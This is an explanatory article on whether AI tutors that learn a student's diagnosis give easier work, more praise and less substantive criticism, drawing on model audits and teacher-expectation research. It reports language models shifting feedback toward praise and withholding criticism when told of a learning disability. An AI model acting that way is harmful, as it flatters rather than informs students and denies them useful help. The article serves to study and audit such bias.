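# Can an AI tutor that knows a student's diagnosis come to expect less of the student?

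## What it means for an AI to expect less of a student

An AI tutor is a program that explains material, sets exercises and comments on a student's work. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, and others are made for schools, such as Khanmigo and SchoolAI. Their makers promise help that fits the individual, so students, parents and teachers tell these systems about the student, sometimes including a diagnosis such as dyslexia, ADHD or autism. Diagnosis-conditioned personalization means that the system changes its teaching, feedback or advice because of that diagnosis.

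When an AI tutor changes how it teaches because it knows a student's diagnosis, the change may be just what the student needs. It may also mean easier work, lower standards or gentler criticism than the student's writing calls for.

In an invented case, a 14-year-old with diagnosed dyslexia has to write a persuasive letter to the school principal about whether community service should be compulsory. The student argues against it, saying that people who have to volunteer do the work badly, so charities end up supervising them, and that students with after-school jobs would lose wages. The reasoning is sound, though the student never answers the obvious reply that some students only find out they like such work by having to try it. The spelling is poor ("volentere", "comunity", "nesesary"). The student pastes the letter into an AI tutor and asks how to improve it. The student then sends the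 identical request with one sentence added: "I have dyslexia."

A good teacher reading the first request would probably mention the missing reply. The test is whether the tutor still mentions it after the second. Any systematic difference between its answers to the two requests is an expectation shift, and a counterfactual audit looks for one by sending such pairs to a model. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, ran nearly this comparison on 600 eighth-grade persuasive essays, half of them on this same assignment. They found that feedback shifted toward praise and simplification when the prompt mentioned a learning disability ("What language models do when told of a diagnosis" has the details).

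### The diagnoses

Dyslexia is a specific learning disorder in which a person has lasting difficulty reading words accurately and fluently, and usually difficulty spelling. Intellectual disability or poor schooling does not explain the difficulty. It is not a difficulty with reasoning. By age 14, some dyslexic students read at an ordinary pace but still spell badly, while others need software to read pages aloud to them.

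The standard psychiatric manual lists inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity as the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), as Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen (2025) summarise in *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies*. One student with ADHD may be unable to sit still, while another sits quietly but misses half the lesson. Either may follow a hard argument easily but forget to hand in the essay.

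Autism involves differences in social communication from early in life, together with repetitive behaviour, intense interests or unusual responses to sound, light or touch. Some autistic people speak little and need daily support, while others hold doctorates.

Intellectual disability begins in childhood and limits a person's reasoning and learning as well as everyday skills, such as handling money. Clinicians grade it from mild to profound, and a student with a mild disability may well learn to read and write and go on to hold a job.

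Of these diagnoses, only intellectual disability includes general intellectual ability in its definition. A tutor therefore has more basis for a cautious forecast with that diagnosis than with dyslexia, though even an intellectual disability doesn't determine what one student can do with one essay. Pierrès and colleagues interviewed 20 students with ADHD, and the four who would not mention it to an AI tutor made a similar point. One of their reasons was that ADHD affects each person differently.

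### How a diagnosis reaches a model

The simplest way for a tutor to learn a student's diagnosis is for the student to type it, but adults with disabilities often avoid doing so. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When asked whether they had disclosed a disability, half first described an instruction, such as saying that they use a screen reader and want no stray asterisks. Such an instruction states a functional need, meaning what helps or hinders the person, without giving a diagnosis. The 14-year-old could similarly write "please ignore the spelling and comment on the argument", which would give the tutor most of the information it needs.

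People in those interviews named the diagnosis itself mainly when the task was medical, or when they expected the assistant to already know what the diagnosis implied. One participant told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, assuming it would work out the consequences. The participant cannot stand, but the assistant still warned them not to stand up too quickly. A diagnosis can imply a lot about a person, but a model won't necessarily work out what it means for that particular person, and may infer too little, as it did here, or too much.

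Students may be more willing to name the condition. Fourteen of the 20 students Pierrès and colleagues interviewed said they would tell an AI tutor about their ADHD, mostly hoping for help that suited them better, such as more flexible planning and more reminders. Only one had done so as of July 2024. The students were all at university in Switzerland and aged 22 or over, so the results are weak evidence about 14-year-olds. Chatbot use has also grown a good deal since 2024.

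Pierrès and colleagues also distinguish between a student mentioning ADHD in passing and a tutor classifying the student as having ADHD, which would take a separate extraction step. This distinction holds for tutors that keep a structured profile of each learner, but it matters less than it once did because a language model needs no such step. Every word in the request can affect its reply, whether or not a field marked "diagnosis" exists.

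The second route is stored information. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions from the user), files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. A remark about dyslexia in September could therefore affect feedback on an essay in March. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the model is trained not to proactively remember health details unless the user explicitly asks, but *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information a user shares can appear in memory.

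Records from real accounts suggest that the warning deserves attention. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 adults who donated their data. Only 4% of the entries followed a message with a recognisable request to remember something, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. The 35% figure is approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time. OpenAI may also have changed the system since the study. Health details are hard to separate from harmless preferences anyway, since an entry such as "Likes short paragraphs because of dyslexia" is both.

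An assistant that remembers a fact about someone can also use it where it isn't wanted. One of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed had told an assistant that caregivers help in the morning. From then on, whenever the assistant suggested drinking water in the evening, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. If a tutor handled dyslexia in the same way, the diagnosis would affect its replies on geometry and history as well as spelling. The shift in its replies might also grow during a conversation or over repeated sessions, and a test with a single message would miss this expectation drift.

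A third route is the prompts that teachers write about their students. Many of these prompts concern the individualized education program (IEP), the legally binding plan for an American student in special education, or the 504 plan, which sets out accommodations under a 1973 disability rights law. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 57% of special education teachers had used AI to help with such plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% the year before (Education Week, 2025). Only 15% had AI write a plan in full, while about a third used it to summarise plans or to choose accommodations, according to K-12 Dive's report on the same survey.

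Teachers enter the student's diagnosis directly into some IEP generators. The generator from MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to teachers, has fields for grade level, disability category and a description of the student, according to Edutopia's *Using AI to Save Time and Reduce the Workload When Writing IEPs*. Knowt's *Free AI IEP Generator* has a required field for disability category and an optional one for standards.

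A generator given only a category can make crude assumptions about the student. *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025), from the Foo Law Lab, a Georgetown University group that tests products for legal compliance, describes MagicSchool's tool adding sensory problems and trouble with transitions to students' plans when testers had given it little more than the word "autism." Teachers can avoid the problem by leaving the category out. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, quotes Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, who gives her writing coach no background on the student, only a rubric and a goal such as writing four or five sentences per answer instead of one to three.

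The last route is through school records, and it is the hardest to examine. Wayground, a platform for quizzes and lessons, can receive a student's IEP and 504 status from Clever, a service that moves data between school systems and learning software, if the district turns this on. The fields record that a student has a plan but not the diagnosis behind it, and Wayground uses them to recommend supports such as reading aloud or a dyslexia-friendly font. Nothing in Wayground's instructions indicates that the status goes into a language model's prompt. Cal Poly DxHub's *Empowering Teachers to Serve Diverse Learners with AI* describes a generative assistant that does seem to draw on student records, since it brings up students' required accommodations while a teacher plans a lesson. In *Smart classrooms, stronger districts*, Petitpas (2026) describes SchoolAI's student tutor as "tuned to their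 grade and their class." That announcement mentions no field for a diagnosis, though teachers' own assistants on the platform can retain any context about a class that the teacher thinks is relevant. Lena Phalen, who worked on the study of 600 essays, told Sparks that researchers do not know what student information such tools can access once schools have built them into their systems.

### Expectation without belief

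An expectation, in the sense that matters to a student, is what a teacher or system treats the student as able to do, and it shows in how they behave. People usually mean something in the teacher's head when they speak of expectations, but this definition also works for language models, without settling the disagreement over whether they have beliefs or how to detect them. The table applies five signs of an expectation to the letter about community service.

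| Sign | What to compare in the two replies |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of tasks | Is the next exercise to answer an opponent's best point, or to correct five misspelt words? |
| Standard applied | Does the letter count as finished with the obvious objection unanswered? |
| Amount and level of criticism | How many problems does the reply raise, and do they concern the argument or only spelling and sentence length? |
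| How soon the tutor gives answers away | Does the student get a hint about the missing objection, or a ready-made paragraph? |
| Forecasts | Asked whether the student should try for the debate team or an advanced English class, what does the tutor advise? |

The standard is the knowledge or skill that a task is meant to teach or test, together with the level that counts as meeting it. For a persuasive letter, the standard is mainly how well the letter persuades. Sometimes the level is a number, which can be misleading. The Foo Law Lab tested two IEP generators and found that the vast majority of their plans defined success as 80% correct. A student could be held to the same 80% with or without a diagnosis, but on an easier skill when the diagnosis is known.

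Criticism needs the closest reading because how much a tutor criticizes and what it criticizes can vary independently. Tan and colleagues borrow two terms from research on how teachers respond to minority students. Positive feedback bias is too much praise, and feedback withholding bias is too little substantive criticism. A short, warm reply to the dyslexic student could show both. A long reply that corrected only spelling would teach the student just as little about the hole in the argument.

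A language model's reply depends on all the text before it, so adding one sentence changes which continuations are likely. If teachers, parents and websites in its training text tended to use softer, simpler language with dyslexic children, the word "dyslexia" can pull the reply in that direction. This doesn't require a low opinion of anyone or a judgement about this particular letter. The explanation is plausible but not established, and the comparison of replies does not depend on it.

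One reply with the diagnosis and one without are not enough for the comparison, however, because a difference between them could be due to chance. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and the Foo Law Lab never got the same output twice from the same input. An expectation shift is a difference that persists across many repetitions ("How to measure lowered expectations in a model" explains how to establish one).

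Not every change in the tutor's feedback is a lowered expectation. If the tutor learns of the student's dyslexia, stops marking each misspelling and comments on the counterargument instead, it has changed the support and kept the standard. "Changing the support without lowering the standard" calls this an accommodation rather than a modification. A student may also ask for gentleness. One participant with an anxiety disorder, interviewed by Taheri and colleagues, tells ChatGPT to be constructive and not to criticise. If ChatGPT then replies more softly, it is following an instruction. The 14-year-old who writes only "I have dyslexia" has given no such instruction, so a softer reply would be a response to the label.

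### The worry as an argument

The suspicion that AI tutors will shortchange students with diagnoses combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal. Set out in order, they are these:

1. A diagnostic label lowers what human evaluators expect, even when the work in front of them is the same. This is a label effect, and "What a diagnostic label does to a teacher's judgement" goes through the experiments on it.
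2. Language models do the same. "What language models do when told of a diagnosis" reports the audits, and "How to measure lowered expectations in a model" deals with what an audit has to get right.
3. The student's needs do not justify the change. "When a diagnosis is fair evidence about a student" and "Changing the support without lowering the standard" test this from two sides, one asking what a diagnosis allows anyone to infer and the other what good support looks like.
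4. The change reaches the student through what the model says: the comments, tasks and advice the student actually receives. The audits in "What language models do when told of a diagnosis" bear on this too, since they examine that text.
5. Receiving less in this way lowers the student's learning. "Whether low expectations lower achievement" takes up this claim, which is about the expectancy effect: a change in a student's achievement caused by someone else's expectation.

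The argument depends much more on its third premise than on its first. The first gives a reason to suspect models, because they learn from what people write, but an audit can find a shift in a model regardless of what teachers do, and teachers could be biased while a particular model is not. The third matters more because if the diagnosis does call for a different reply, the shift is good teaching, and a tutor that ignored the diagnosis would be failing the student.

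The fourth premise can fail in ordinary situations. A teacher may read the draft feedback and add the missing comment, or the student may skip the praise and ask what is wrong with the argument. When a model drafts a plan for a teacher, the student never reads the model's words, so the model can affect the student only through goals the teacher accepts.

The fifth is the only one about results, and it is the one that would make the problem large. Even if it were false, the tutor could still have treated the student wrongly. Suppose the dyslexic student's writing improves just as much either way, because a parent or a friend points out the unanswered objection. The student still asked how to make the letter better, and the tutor withheld its most useful comment because of a diagnosis that had no bearing on the argument. "When different treatment becomes discrimination" discusses whether that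 is unlawful. Whether the student also learns less depends on how strongly other people's expectations affect achievement, which psychologists have debated since the 1960s.

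## Whether low expectations lower achievement

The debate began with an experiment in 1965, when Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, gave an IQ test to the pupils of a public elementary school in a poor community. They told the teachers that it was the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which could identify children about to make a leap in intellectual growth, and gave them a list of the children it had supposedly identified. In fact, they had chosen about a fifth of the school at random, so apart from chance, the listed children differed from their classmates only in what their teachers expected of them.

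*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reported that over the school year the 65 listed children gained 12.2 IQ points on average, while the other 255 gained 8.4. Most of the advantage in this result, the most famous in the field, came from just 19 listed children in the two youngest grades, seven first graders and twelve second graders. The listed first graders gained 15.4 points more than their classmates, and the listed second graders gained 9.5 more. From third to sixth grade, the difference was never above 3.4 points and was slightly negative in one grade.

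Critics first attacked the IQ test. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, summarizes objections the psychologist Robert Thorndike raised in 1968. A six-year-old's score on a written test depends a good deal on whether the child tries the questions, and the youngest children's first scores were oddly low and scattered. A teacher's encouragement might therefore have raised their scores by increasing their effort, without changing their intelligence. The teachers also gave the final test themselves, so they could have coached the children they expected to do well.

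Janet Elashoff and Richard Snow also criticized the analysis, concluding in 1971 that the data could not support the findings. Some of the individual scores are very strange. One listed child went from an IQ of 17 to 110, and another from 113 to 211. Without five gains of this kind, the difference between listed and unlisted children disappears. A child with an IQ of 17 would have a profound intellectual disability and would be unlikely to sit a written test in an ordinary classroom. Even the unlisted first and second graders gained 27 points on the reasoning part of the test without any intervention, which Rosenthal and Jacobson themselves found remarkable.

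In a 1971 reply, Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin argued that several attempts to repeat the result might have failed because of faults in the studies, such as when in the school year teachers heard the false news. Rosenthal had already reported a failure of his own in a footnote to the original book. When the experiment was repeated at two middle-class schools in the Midwest, the listed children gained no advantage in total IQ. On the reasoning part of the test, the listed boys did better than other boys but the listed girls did worse than other girls, the reverse of the first result.

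### How long the teacher has known the student

Raudenbush collected 18 experiments that had tried to raise teachers' expectations and then measured pupils' IQ. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. But the experiments differed in how long teachers had taught the pupils before researchers told them which ones to expect more of.

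| Weeks of teaching before the false information | Experiments | Average effect on IQ, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 |

The number of weeks teachers had known the children accounted for more than half of the variation between the experiments. Raudenbush explains that teachers who know a child disregard information that contradicts what they have seen, while teachers who have just met the child have no observations to weigh against it. In one of the failed experiments, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that they had never expected the improvement the test supposedly predicted.

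An effect of 0.32 is modest, but it would matter to a school. Raudenbush calculates that if a school put the top half of scorers in an academic track, about 58% of the children whose teachers expected a spurt would get in, compared with 42% of the others.

These comparisons also answer part of Thorndike's criticism. Among the experiments with little prior contact, the effect was about the same whether a tester sat with each child or tested a whole group on paper. It also appeared when the testers did not know which children were on the list, though it was smaller (0.21, against 0.34 when they knew). Raudenbush is cautious about the second comparison, because in the one experiment that randomly assigned whether testers knew, the effect appeared only when they did. Researchers who reached teachers early also tended to take more trouble over the deception, for example by faking past grades as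 well as test scores, so part of the effect attributed to timing may be due to a more persuasive deception.

An AI tutor that reads "I have dyslexia" in the first message is in much the same position as a teacher in week zero, with no months of lessons to weigh against whatever it associates with the word. Unlike the week-zero teachers, it has a sample of the student's writing, because the letter about community service is in the same request, and a careful reader could see from the letter that the student argues well. That may not be enough, because Tan and colleagues found that the feedback shifted even though the model had the identical essay both times. A tutor with memory could build up evidence about the student over time, as a teacher does, but only if it stores what the student has done well and not just the diagnosis.

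Raudenbush found an effect in first and second grade (0.31), almost none from third to sixth (0.04), and an effect again in seventh grade (0.25, from three comparisons), when pupils move to a new school whose teachers have heard nothing about them. The seventh-grade result would be surprising if the effect depended on small children being impressionable. It is also a reason for concern about the invented 14-year-old, who is closest in age to the seventh graders in these experiments.

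All of this concerns IQ, which is probably harder to change than school achievement. In an earlier synthesis that Raudenbush cites, Smith found that expectations had an average effect of 0.16 on IQ and 0.38 on achievement.

### Expecting less

All of those experiments tried to raise expectations. Researchers have good reason not to try lowering them, because convincing teachers that a child is less able than they thought could hurt the child. But the argument about AI tutors concerns lowered expectations, and the effects of lowering expectations may not mirror those of raising them.

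In 1982, the psychologist Elisha Babad and colleagues studied the Golem effect, in which a teacher's low expectations harm a student's performance. They separated teachers who were easily swayed by a child's background from those who were not, then compared how each group treated students they expected much of and students they expected little of. *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reports that the easily swayed teachers were distinctly negative toward the students they expected little of, and that those students performed particularly badly. The other teachers treated their students much alike. However, the teachers had nominated the weak students themselves, presumably for reasons, so some of the poor performance probably existed before the teachers treated them differently.

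Low expectations may even bring a student more help. Raudenbush mentions a 1968 experiment, left out of the 18, with children who had intellectual disabilities and lived in an institution. Staff were led to expect more of some of the children, and those children's IQs fell, possibly because the counsellors spent their time with the children who seemed needier. This is one old experiment and the explanation is a guess, but it is one of the few experiments that involved children with a disability, and its result counts against the idea that higher expectations always help.

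### A small average, or a large effect in some classrooms

The best-known sceptic is the social psychologist Lee Jussim. In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that expectations do change achievement, but usually not by much, with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Only slightly more than a third of the attempts to replicate the Pygmalion result had found a statistically significant effect. They also think the effects are more likely to fade than to build up over the years. In a later chapter, *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim describes the effects as "generally weak, fragile, and fleeting."

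If a teacher expects in September that a student will do badly in June, and the student does, the teacher may have caused the result or may just have read the student's work correctly. Jussim (2007) argues in *Teacher Expectations* that accuracy explains most of the link between teachers' expectations and students' achievement, and that self-fulfilling effects are "typically small but occasionally large."

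This is a good objection to anyone who takes the raw correlation as proof of harm, but it is a weaker defense of an AI tutor that shifts its expectations. The two requests about community service contain the same letter, so the student's work can't justify different expectations. Only the diagnosis could, and only if dyslexia predicts something about the argument (discussed in "When a diagnosis is fair evidence about a student").

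Jussim and Harber also suggest an exception, that expectations may have powerful effects on students from stigmatized groups, which could include students with diagnoses. The groups in that research were mostly students from poor families and ethnic minorities, so applying the finding to students with dyslexia is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

Rubie-Davies and Hattie give far larger numbers. They looked for researchers who had repeatedly compared kinds of teacher, and found three. Babad compared biased teachers with unbiased ones, Rhona Weinstein compared teachers who treat strong and weak students very differently with those who treat them much alike, and Rubie-Davies compared teachers who expect a lot of a whole class with those who expect little. The average differences between the contrasting kinds were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.87 standard deviations.

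Those figures measure something different from Jussim's, so the two don't conflict. Jussim's correlation measures how closely students' results follow what a teacher expects of them. Rubie-Davies and Hattie compare teachers from opposite ends of a range, which makes any difference look bigger, and they average over many kinds of outcome, including some that aren't achievement. The difference of 1.97 in one of Babad's studies, for example, concerns how dogmatic biased teachers were in their behavior. Other differences concern what students noticed about their treatment, or how teachers described their own personality.

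The achievement results in the same review are smaller and less uniform. In a study of 31 teachers and 692 students, those with high-expectation teachers started level in reading and were ahead by 0.36 at the end of the year. An earlier study with nine teachers found a difference of 0.97. These results are also hard to interpret, because the low-expectation teachers explained new ideas less, gave less feedback and handled behaviour worse. Rubie-Davies and Hattie say that they "were not effective teachers." Their students might have learned less even if the teachers had expected more of them.

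Weinstein's work does more to reconcile the two camps. In classrooms where students saw the teacher treating strong and weak students very differently, the teacher's expectations predicted year-end results after allowing for earlier achievement, with effects of 0.37 in reading and 0.40 in mathematics. In classrooms with little differential treatment, the effects were about zero. The average across both kinds of classroom is small, as Jussim says, but it understates the effect in the first kind.

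We need to know whether an AI tutor is more like a biased teacher or a fair one. A school has both kinds, and a student who gets a biased teacher one year may well get a fair one the next. But students who use the same AI tutor all get the same model, and if it expects less of dyslexic students, it will still expect less of them after they move up a grade.

### Expectations that nobody planted

Economists have since found ways to study the expectations teachers form on their own. This is hard because teachers expect more of students who are going to do well anyway. To get around this problem, Hill and Jones (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, used records from North Carolina, where teachers had to rate each student's mastery on a four-level scale just after the state exam and before seeing the score. Some teachers consistently give higher ratings than others to similar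 students. Hill and Jones used other years' classes to measure how generously each teacher rated students, then followed individual students as they moved from harsher to more generous teachers.

Hill and Jones found that students scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher on exams when their teacher's expectation was one level higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The exams were multiple choice and the teachers did not grade them, so generous marking can't explain the gain. Hill and Jones also checked that next year's teacher had no influence on this year's score, as should be true if the method works. Unlike the Pygmalion experiments, their study covers pessimistic teachers as well as optimistic ones.

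The gains generally did not last into later years, which fits Jussim's view. The one exception was students who had the same teacher two years in a row, for whom the first year's expectation had an even larger effect on the second year's scores. An AI tutor that a student keeps from grade to grade, with its memory on, looks more like this exception than like a new teacher each year.

Another way to measure the effect of expectations is to compare teachers who disagree about the same student. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) used an American survey in which two teachers each predicted how far the same tenth grader would get in education. The study used one teacher's prediction to account for what both could see of the student, such as grades and ambition, and the remaining difference between the predictions to estimate the effect of the other teacher's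 optimism. Higher expectations made students more likely to complete college, with an elasticity of 0.12, meaning that a 10% higher expectation raised the chance of completion by roughly 1.2%.

Hill and Jones point out that Papageorge and colleagues also found teachers were too optimistic about nearly all students, but more so about white students than black students. This complicates the defence that low expectations are merely accurate. If optimism helps, a student who gets a realistic forecast can lose out when classmates get overly optimistic ones. A tutor could be perfectly calibrated about dyslexic students' chances in an advanced English class and still put them at a disadvantage if it encourages everyone else to take the class.

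A third approach is to ask classmates how much a teacher believes in students' potential, so that the results do not depend on students reporting on their own treatment. In data on 16,176 students, classmates' perceptions predicted gains in mathematics scores up to three years later, about as well as other factors that educators take seriously. Attitude seemed to explain part of the link, as students whose teachers believed in them were less likely to dismiss schoolwork as unimportant. A second study covered 188 class sections to which schools had assigned teachers at random. This addresses the concern that hopeful teachers simply get better classes, but it cannot separate a teacher's belief in students from other good qualities that may come with it. The three-year result is also hard to reconcile with the fading that Hill and Jones found.

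### Trying to raise what teachers expect

If expectations affect achievement, raising them should help. By 2018, at least 19 programmes had tried to raise the expectations of practising teachers and trainees, some lasting a day and others more than a year. They taught teachers about expectancy effects, coached them in the habits of high-expectation teachers or challenged their beliefs about particular groups of students. Across the usable results, teachers' expectations rose by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (five studies) and students' achievement by 0.30 (seven studies). The achievement estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.09 to 0.51.

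This evidence is the most encouraging in the field, but it supports a causal link between expectations and achievement less strongly than it appears to. Only three of the programmes measured both. Most of them also taught teachers to give all students more feedback or ask them more questions, which could raise achievement whatever the teachers believed. In one year-long trial, students gained in mathematics but not in reading, and the teachers had applied more of the training in their mathematics lessons. The one programme aimed at students with special needs produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

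The ambiguity matters less for a language model, because its expectation is how it treats the student. The programmes suggest that changing how people treat students is worthwhile.

### How an expectation gets to the student

According to Hill and Jones's summary, Rosenthal proposed in 1973 that teachers convey expectations in four ways. Climate is the warmth and support a teacher gives. Feedback is how much the teacher's comments concern the student's actual performance. Input is the amount and difficulty of the material, and output is how many chances the student gets to respond and succeed. A 1985 meta-analysis by Harris and Rosenthal linked all four to both teachers' expectations and students' achievement, with the strongest links for climate and input.

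Communicating only in text doesn't restrict the input channel, since the tutor still chooses what work to set. If it keeps setting the dyslexic student spelling exercises, the student will have had less practice at arguing by the end of a term. Harm through this channel also depends least on the student's psychology. Students have to be asked to answer objections to learn how, so one who isn't asked falls behind even without noticing the low expectation or feeling discouraged by it.

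An AI tutor can also convey its expectations through feedback. In the classrooms Rubie-Davies observed, high-expectation teachers praised students much less often than low-expectation teachers did, and much more often told them something they could use to improve. By this standard, the shift toward praise that Tan and colleagues found is a change for the worse. It is less certain how much feedback affects achievement. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) studied 1,026 first graders in Germany and looked at feedback in 19 of the classrooms. Teachers with inaccurately high expectations of a student gave that student more comments on performance, but the researchers could not confirm that these comments explained the link between expectations and achievement.

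Output applies only partly to a text tutor. In a classroom, it includes whom the teacher calls on and how long the teacher waits for an answer. A text tutor makes neither choice, but it does decide whether to ask the student for the missing counterargument or write it for them, and whether to invite another draft.

Climate, the warmth or coldness a teacher shows a student, carries over least to a text tutor. Much of the bias Babad found showed in teachers' faces and bodies. Biased teachers showed dislike without saying it, and students could tell what a teacher expected from less than ten seconds of video. A text tutor has no face or body, though a tutor that speaks aloud can convey some of the same signals through tone. A written reply can still be warm or cold, and for students with dyslexia the more likely problem is too much warmth.

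The closest test of whether written words alone can affect achievement comes from a chain of private schools in Pakistan. Asim, Jain and Khandelwal, in *Personalized Teacher Attention and Student Achievement*, had mathematics teachers write down a score that each of their students could reach. The researchers then randomly chose which classrooms' students would receive the teacher's expectation in a private message, together with their last score. The teachers did not know who had received what, so they could not change their behaviour in class to match. Among 1,537 students in grades 3 to 8, those who got the message did 0.21 standard deviations better in mathematics than those who got nothing, and the weakest students gained most.

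That is a large effect for a message, and tone of voice played no part in it. But students who received only their last score, with no expectation attached, did 0.18 better, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, students took both kinds of message as a sign that the teacher was paying attention to them. Asim and colleagues seem to have reinterpreted their findings, since they called an earlier version of the paper *Great Expectations?* and built the later one around attention. A program may not be able to send the same signal, because students know that it answers everybody.

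The content of the message had some effect. Each teacher had written two target scores, and students who happened to receive the higher one gained more (0.27, in the earlier version). Achievement rose by about two points for every ten percentage points by which the target exceeded a student's previous score. A year later the gains had disappeared on average, though students whose targets had been far above their previous scores were still ahead. No student in the trial received a low expectation, so the trial gives no direct estimate of how one would affect achievement.

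These results make it plausible that a tutor's lowered expectations would reduce what a student learns, though probably only by a little in any one year. None of the studies tested the whole connection, since each covered a different part of it, and none involved an AI tutor. Research on students with diagnoses mostly examines what shapes teachers' expectations, rather than how those expectations affect students. *A systematic review of the teacher expectation literature* (Wang, Rubie-Davies and Meissel, 2018) sorted 142 studies by theme and grouped the work on learning disabilities with the influences on teachers' expectations.

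To test this directly, researchers could recruit dyslexic students who all use the same tutor for several months, tell the tutor about the diagnosis for a random half of them, and then have every student write a persuasive letter without the tutor's help. Graders who knew nothing about the students would score the arguments. Unlike the Pygmalion experimenters, the researchers would not have to deceive anyone, because the diagnosis would be true and the students could agree to the trial beforehand.

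## What a diagnostic label does to a teacher's judgement

The argument about AI tutors starts from the label effect in human judgement, which is the change in people's judgement of a student caused by the diagnostic label itself. Lower average ratings for students with learning disabilities don't establish this effect, because teachers may give them simply because many of those students are struggling. To isolate the effect, researchers show the same child, essay or written description to two randomly chosen groups of people and mention a diagnosis to only one group. Any difference between the groups' average judgements then comes from either the label or chance. The label can raise or lower people's judgements.

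### Five descriptions of one child

Many of the classic experiments date from the 1970s. Fogel (1977), in *The Effects of Trait Labels on Teacher Evaluations of Target Behaviors*, showed 30 primary school teachers the same 12-minute video of a normal child in a classroom. Before watching, each teacher spent five minutes reading what looked like a summary of the child's school file. Six teachers read each of the five versions. Four versions described the child as emotionally disturbed, learning disabled, "educable mentally retarded" (the term then in use for a mild intellectual disability) or normal, and the fifth stated that no information was available.

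The teachers then did three tasks. They counted certain behaviours in the video, such as playing and leaving the chair, after practising on other recordings. They ticked which of 30 statements about problem behaviour fitted the child. They also circled the errors in a paragraph that the child had supposedly copied from the blackboard.

Teachers who had read "learning disabled" ticked an average of 4.4 statements out of every ten, while those who had read "normal" ticked 1.9. When the same teachers counted how often the child left the chair, the groups did not differ significantly. Fogel suggests that the descriptions did not affect the counts because the teachers had been trained, had precise definitions of each behaviour, and knew that someone would check their accuracy. Earlier experiments with college students had also found an effect on impressions but not on counts.

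Fogel had also expected the labels to affect the marking, but found no effect. This is weak evidence that marking is safe from bias, because the teachers marked the same paragraph very differently. Within the "normal" group, the number of circles ranged from 21 to 243, partly because some teachers circled whole words and others circled single letters. With six teachers in a group, even a large bias could have gone unnoticed.

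Besides the label, each file also gave IQ and achievement scores typical of the diagnosis, so a teacher who saw more problems in the "learning disabled" child may have been responding to the low scores. The experiment shows that a description can affect what teachers see in a child, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnosis.

Even so, correcting "comunity" in the 14-year-old's letter about community service is like counting, since there is a right answer. Deciding whether the argument is good enough, and whether its missing reply is worth mentioning, is much more like rating. If labels mainly affect such open judgements, they will do the most damage to the feedback that a persuasive letter most needs.

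### Sixty experiments combined

Researchers have since pooled the results of 60 experiments on label effects in a meta-analysis. The experiments appeared between 1962 and 2021 and involved 8,295 participants, nearly all adults, who judged children or teenagers. The researchers included only experiments that changed the label and kept everything else about the child, such as grades and behaviour, the same.

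They measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (how much individual ratings vary), with a slight correction for small samples. A negative g means that people judged the labelled child more harshly.

The overall effect was g = −0.42, with a plausible range of −0.56 to −0.28. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard the label would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't hear it about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if labels had no effect.

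| Which results | Average g | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.42 | Yes |
| Academic judgements | −0.62 | Yes |
| Attitudes toward the child | +0.21 | No |
| Intellectual disability labels | −0.51 | Yes |
| Learning disability labels | −0.50 | Yes |
| ADHD labels | −0.30 | No |
| Participants received only the label | −1.26 | Yes |
| Participants watched a video | −0.42 | Yes |
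| Participants read a description | −0.37 | Yes |
| Participants received a combination of materials | −0.20 | No |

The effect was largest for academic judgements, which matter most for a tutor. These included forecasts of test results and careers, ratings of intelligence, and recommendations for gifted programmes. In several of the experiments, teachers were less inclined to refer a talented child to a gifted programme after hearing that the child had a learning disability. The student with the letter could meet the same reluctance when asking about an advanced English class.

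People's willingness to work with the child, and their confidence that they could, did not drop in the same way. People can therefore expect less of a student while being just as willing to teach them, so a warm manner in a teacher or chatbot does not prove high expectations.

The academic figure is weaker evidence about feedback on essays than it might seem, because only six of the 46 results behind it concerned the quality of a particular piece of work. In *Effects of behavioral disability labels, writing performance* (1987), Graham and Leone reported an experiment close to the letter's case. Telling examiners about an emotional or behavioural disability did not significantly change the scores they gave to children's writing, but the quality of the writing did. However, an emotional disability has no obvious connection with writing, so a dyslexia label might affect examiners differently.

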